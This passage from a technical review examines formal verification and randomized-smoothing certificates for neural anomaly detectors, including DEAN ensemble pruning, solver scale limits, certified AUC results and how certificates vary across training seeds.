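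DEAN also appeared the most robust, measured by the upper bound divided by the threshold. RandNet's ratios were more than 100 times as high. However, this ratio can be high because the detector is fragile or because the proven bound is loose, and Böing and colleagues attribute part of the difference to looser bounds for RandNet. DEAN's average AUROC on unaltered data was 88.9%, compared with 91.0% for RandNet, and on one dataset it was 74.3%, compared with 87.3%. Choosing a detector because it is easy to verify can therefore mean missing more anomalies.

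### Ruling out false alarms does not rule out evasion

Böing and colleagues prove that small changes to a normal input can't cause a false alarm, but they don't rule out an attacker hiding an anomaly. A detector that gave every input a score of 0 would pass their check however large the allowed changes were, and would never detect an anomaly.

To rule out evasion, the tester has to prove a lower bound on the score an anomaly can reach within the budget. In the averaging autoencoder, the anomaly (1.0, 0.2) scores 0.32, and PGD lowered this to 0.18 with a budget of 0.1. Splitting the ranges into four cases as before proves that the score can't fall below 0.125, so a threshold of 0.1 always catches this anomaly within that budget. The same approach should work for DEAN, but the bound could be loose because different networks may reach their smallest errors on different inputs, and any network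 whose error can reach zero adds nothing to the bound.

Proofs that cover only inputs near the normal data can also miss serious weaknesses elsewhere. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that autoencoders sometimes reconstruct anomalies far from the normal data so well that the anomalies go undetected.

*Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) proves a minimum reconstruction error for inputs that fall outside the intervals of normal values its detector learns. This bound is relevant to evasion because it limits how normal such an input can look to the detector. The proof requires a decoder whose output can change only at a limited rate, and using this decoder lowered the mean AUROC on six datasets from 90.8% to 85.1%. The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs that fall outside only some of the intervals,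 which the paper says is the usual case for real anomalies.

Another approach bounds the reconstruction itself. *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool* (Pal and Johnson, 2022) studies a five-layer autoencoder that cleans up signals of 100 time points before they reach a controller. The paper computes the range of possible outputs when a spike disturbs the signal. In its example, all 100 outputs stayed within a wide band around the undisturbed signal, and 95 stayed within a narrower one. This helps show whether the controller will receive usable data, but not whether a detector would notice the spike.

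### Removing the worst members of the ensemble

Böing and colleagues also used the solver's results to repair DEAN. They sorted the networks by their largest errors and removed the worst until the upper bound fell below the threshold. In the three-network example, removing one of the networks whose largest error is 0.2 lowers the bound to √(0.05/2) ≈ 0.158, which is below the threshold of 0.16 and completes the proof.

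For one MNIST image, Böing and colleagues could keep 856 of the 1,000 networks with almost no loss of AUROC. They could have removed more than half before AUROC fell sharply. The repair also lowered the upper bounds for other normal images, probably because the same networks were unstable on them too. However, the repair does not certify those images, and Böing and colleagues say that robustness on all inputs would require a more powerful method. Removing networks can't help if the budget is so large that even the most stable network can exceed the threshold.

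The repair removes networks from the ensemble without retraining the others, but this changes the ensemble's scores, so the result is a new detector. Its owner should measure the detection rate and false-alarm rate again. Böing and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.15 and reported AUROC but no detection rate. Removing the networks that react most strongly to small changes may lower the scores of anomalies. The detector could then miss more anomalies at that threshold even if its AUROC stayed the same.

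### How large a detector a solver can handle

Verification programs have improved since the DEAN study. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN took first place. It runs on a graphics processor and computes ranges for a network's values layer by layer, much as in the averaging example. It adjusts these ranges to make them as narrow as possible, and splits the problem into cases when they are too wide.

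The competition's tasks included a network for detecting shifts in data, with 792 inputs and up to 855,000 parameters, and malware classifiers with about 4,000 inputs and up to 1.5 million parameters. The vision transformers for classifying images had at most 76,000 parameters. Khan and Krawczyk's nearest-neighbour detector uses a vision transformer with 22 million, nearly 300 times as many, so a solver is unlikely to produce useful proofs for it. The competition did include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks changed only one pixel. It also included larger networks containing vision transformers, but these had only four or five inputs.

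Tree models have no useful gradient for PGD or CLEVER, but solvers can still verify them. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the time needed to verify a single tree grows in proportion to its size. Verifying an ensemble exactly is much harder in general, but the paper's algorithm can stop at any time and still give a valid lower bound on the smallest change that alters the decision. The experiments cover random forests and boosted trees used as classifiers. An isolation forest also adds up one number from each tree, so a similar method should work for it.

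A proof of one component may not cover the whole system. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) examines software that detects and classifies anomalies in reaction wheels, which turn satellites. The software combines neural networks with physics-based calculations. Verifying all of it was impractical, so the study verified the networks separately.

Rounding can also mean that a proof doesn't hold for the deployed detector. Many verification programs are built on the assumption that networks use exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues warn that an input very close to a decision boundary may fall on either side depending on how the software performs the calculation. An owner should therefore be wary of a proof that leaves almost no margin below the threshold.

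### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs only a detector's decisions, so it works on detectors of any size or type. It replaces each single decision with a vote:

1. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number.
2. Run the detector on every copy and count the alarms.
3. Use the majority decision.
4. Calculate a value $p$ that the true share of noisy copies with the majority decision almost certainly reaches or exceeds.

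If $p$ is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the majority decision. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.125 and the detector flags at least 97.7% of noisy copies of an anomaly. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.977)$ is about 2, the certified radius is $2\sigma = 0.25$. Altering the anomaly shifts all its noisy copies, but their new distribution overlaps the old one, so the share flagged can only fall gradually. A perturbation of length 0.125 can lower that share to 84% at worst, and lowering it to 50% takes a perturbation of length 0.25.

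The certificate has a small chance of being wrong because the tester can't try every possible noise pattern. If 1,000 out of 1,000 copies raise the alarm, the tester can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 99.3%. With $\sigma$ at 0.125, that gives a radius of about 0.31, the largest that 1,000 copies can certify at this confidence.

As Franco and colleagues point out, the certificate covers the smoothed detector, not the original. The original might pass the same anomaly as normal after a much smaller change. The owner has to deploy the noise and the voting to get the guarantee, which changes the deployed function even though the weights stay the same. Running the detector on many noisy copies also slows every decision. A detector that takes 10 milliseconds per input would need 10 seconds for 1,000 copies processed one at a time.

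A detector trained without noise may also give unreliable votes on noisy inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy falls sharply for an image classifier trained without noise. The owner could put a denoiser in front of the detector, but the denoiser might remove the anomaly along with the noise, as DiffPure did with defects in photographs.

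### Certified AUC and the cost of noise

Cao and colleagues smoothed AdvRAD, their detector based on a diffusion model. A certified radius depends on the threshold, so they calculated a certified AUC that combines results from many thresholds. At each threshold, they used the certified radii to work out which decisions are certain to stay the same under a perturbation of a given length. The table gives the results for two MVTec AD categories, as percentages. The column for radius 0 gives the smoothed detector's AUROC without an attack.

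| Category | Noise $\sigma$ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.0625 | 100 | 99.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Grid | 0.125 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 0 |
| Grid | 0.25 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| Bottle | 0.0625 | 99.9 | 95.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottle | 0.125 | 99.9 | 97.8 | 92.0 | 0 |
| Bottle | 0.25 | 66.5 | 47.3 | 28.8 | 12.4 |

For images of metal grids, a noise level of 0.25 gave a certified AUC of 98.2% at a radius of 0.2. For bottles, the same noise lowered AUROC to 66.5% even without an attack. Cao and colleagues explain that strong noise can hide the features that make an image anomalous. The owner therefore has to choose between a small certified radius and a larger one at which the detector may miss defects.

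The zeros probably don't mean that the detector fails completely. They all occur at radii of at least $1.6\sigma$, which may be too large to certify with the number of noisy copies used. With 100 copies and 99.9% confidence, for example, the largest certifiable radius is about $1.5\sigma$, even if the detector makes the same decision on every copy.

Cao and colleagues apply the guarantee to the mean score of the noisy copies, but the argument supports it only for the majority vote. Suppose the threshold is 1, 60% of the copies score 1.1, and the rest score 0. Most copies score above the threshold, but the mean is 0.66, so a detector that used the mean would not raise the alarm. If Cao and colleagues made their predictions from the mean, as they describe, the certified AUCs may not be strict guarantees.

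Even a valid radius of 0.2 is small for an image. The 256-by-256 images in this test contain 196,608 colour values. If they run from 0 to 1, the certificate covers a change of 51 levels to one value, but only about 0.12 levels if every value changes equally. The L-infinity attacks in the same paper could change every value by two levels.

A similar gap appears with far fewer features. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies only changes to a chosen subset of the traffic features. Within that subset, an L2 radius of 0.05 covers L-infinity changes of only about 0.010 to 0.013, while the attacker's smallest L-infinity budget was 0.05. Covering that budget would require an L2 radius of 0.19 to 0.26.

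### Certificates for time series

Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, smooth the anomaly score instead of the decision. Anomaly scores often have no upper limit, so a few extreme values could distort the mean, and they use the median instead. For an input altered by at most $r$ in L2 length, the new median lies between two percentiles of the original noisy scores:

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

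If both $r$ and $\sigma$ are 0.5, these are about the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the 16th percentile of an anomaly's scores is above the threshold, the attacker can't hide the anomaly. If the 84th percentile of a normal input's scores is at or below the threshold, the attacker can't cause a false alarm.

A slightly delayed signal is very far from the original in L2 distance, so Liu and colleagues convert the guarantee to dynamic time warping (DTW) distance, which allows small shifts in time before comparing the values. Their method works with already-trained detectors. The table gives some of their results with 1,000 noisy copies and $\sigma = 0.5$. The certified share is the proportion of test inputs with a DTW radius above zero.

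| Data | Detector | F1, original | F1, smoothed | Certified share | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil-moisture satellite | COUTA | 0.794 | 0.961 | 51.1% | 0.037 |
| Mars rover | COUTA | 0.911 | 0.706 | 55.9% | 0.057 |
| SWAN | TimesNet | 0.770 | 0.773 | 10.6% | 0.013 |
| Water | DeepSVDDTS | 0.512 | 0.513 | 99.5% | 0.189 |
| Credit cards | COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 99.9% | 0.232 |

The credit-card result shows why a certified share is not enough by itself. Nearly every decision had a certificate, but the smoothed detector's F1-score was almost zero and its AUROC was 30%. A certificate guarantees that a decision will stay the same, even if it is wrong. Liu and colleagues also report certified F1-scores, which are more useful to an owner because they give credit only for decisions that are both correct and certified.

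Smoothing often helps beyond the certified radius, but measuring how much requires an attack. On one dataset, an attack with a DTW budget of 1.0 lowered COUTA's F1-score from 0.682 to 0.084 without smoothing, while the smoothed version scored 0.948 under attack. That budget is well above the average certified radius, so a stronger attack might do more damage. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) also uses the median score of noisy copies, combined with a measure of how much the scores vary. The paper evaluates this detector with attacks and gives no certificate, so its results depend on how strong the attacks were.

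### Ten copies of the same network

A certificate applies to one trained model, and another copy of the same design may do much worse. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. All ten were about 99.4% or 99.5% accurate. Le and Cao then used α,β-CROWN to try to certify each classifier on the same 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

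At an L-infinity budget of 0.007, the classifiers had certificates for an average of 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. The standard deviation of their accuracy was only 0.057 points. The same experiment with photographs of frost on Mars gave a standard deviation of up to 11.8 points. Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers that reported improvements in certified robustness, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points. None of the papers gave confidence intervals, so some of the improvements may be due to favorable random seeds.

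Some of the variation may come from the verification program instead of the classifiers. An image counts as certified only if the program finishes its proof in time, so a classifier that is harder to analyse appears less robust. Attacking the uncertified images would show how many of them an attacker can exploit.

Le and Cao also split the 100 images in half to check whether the best-performing seeds stayed ahead on different images. On MNIST, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.966, so the differences between classifiers were consistent. On the Mars photographs, it fell as low as 0.311, perhaps partly because the differences there were small. At that budget, the standard deviation across classifiers was 5.9 points, or about three images in a half of 50.

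These were classifiers, and DEAN or a smoothed detector may not vary as much. But an owner still can't rely on a certificate from someone else's copy, and retraining a detector with a new seed means proving its robustness again. The new proofs should also include inputs that weren't used to choose the seed, because the best of ten results on one test set may partly reflect luck.
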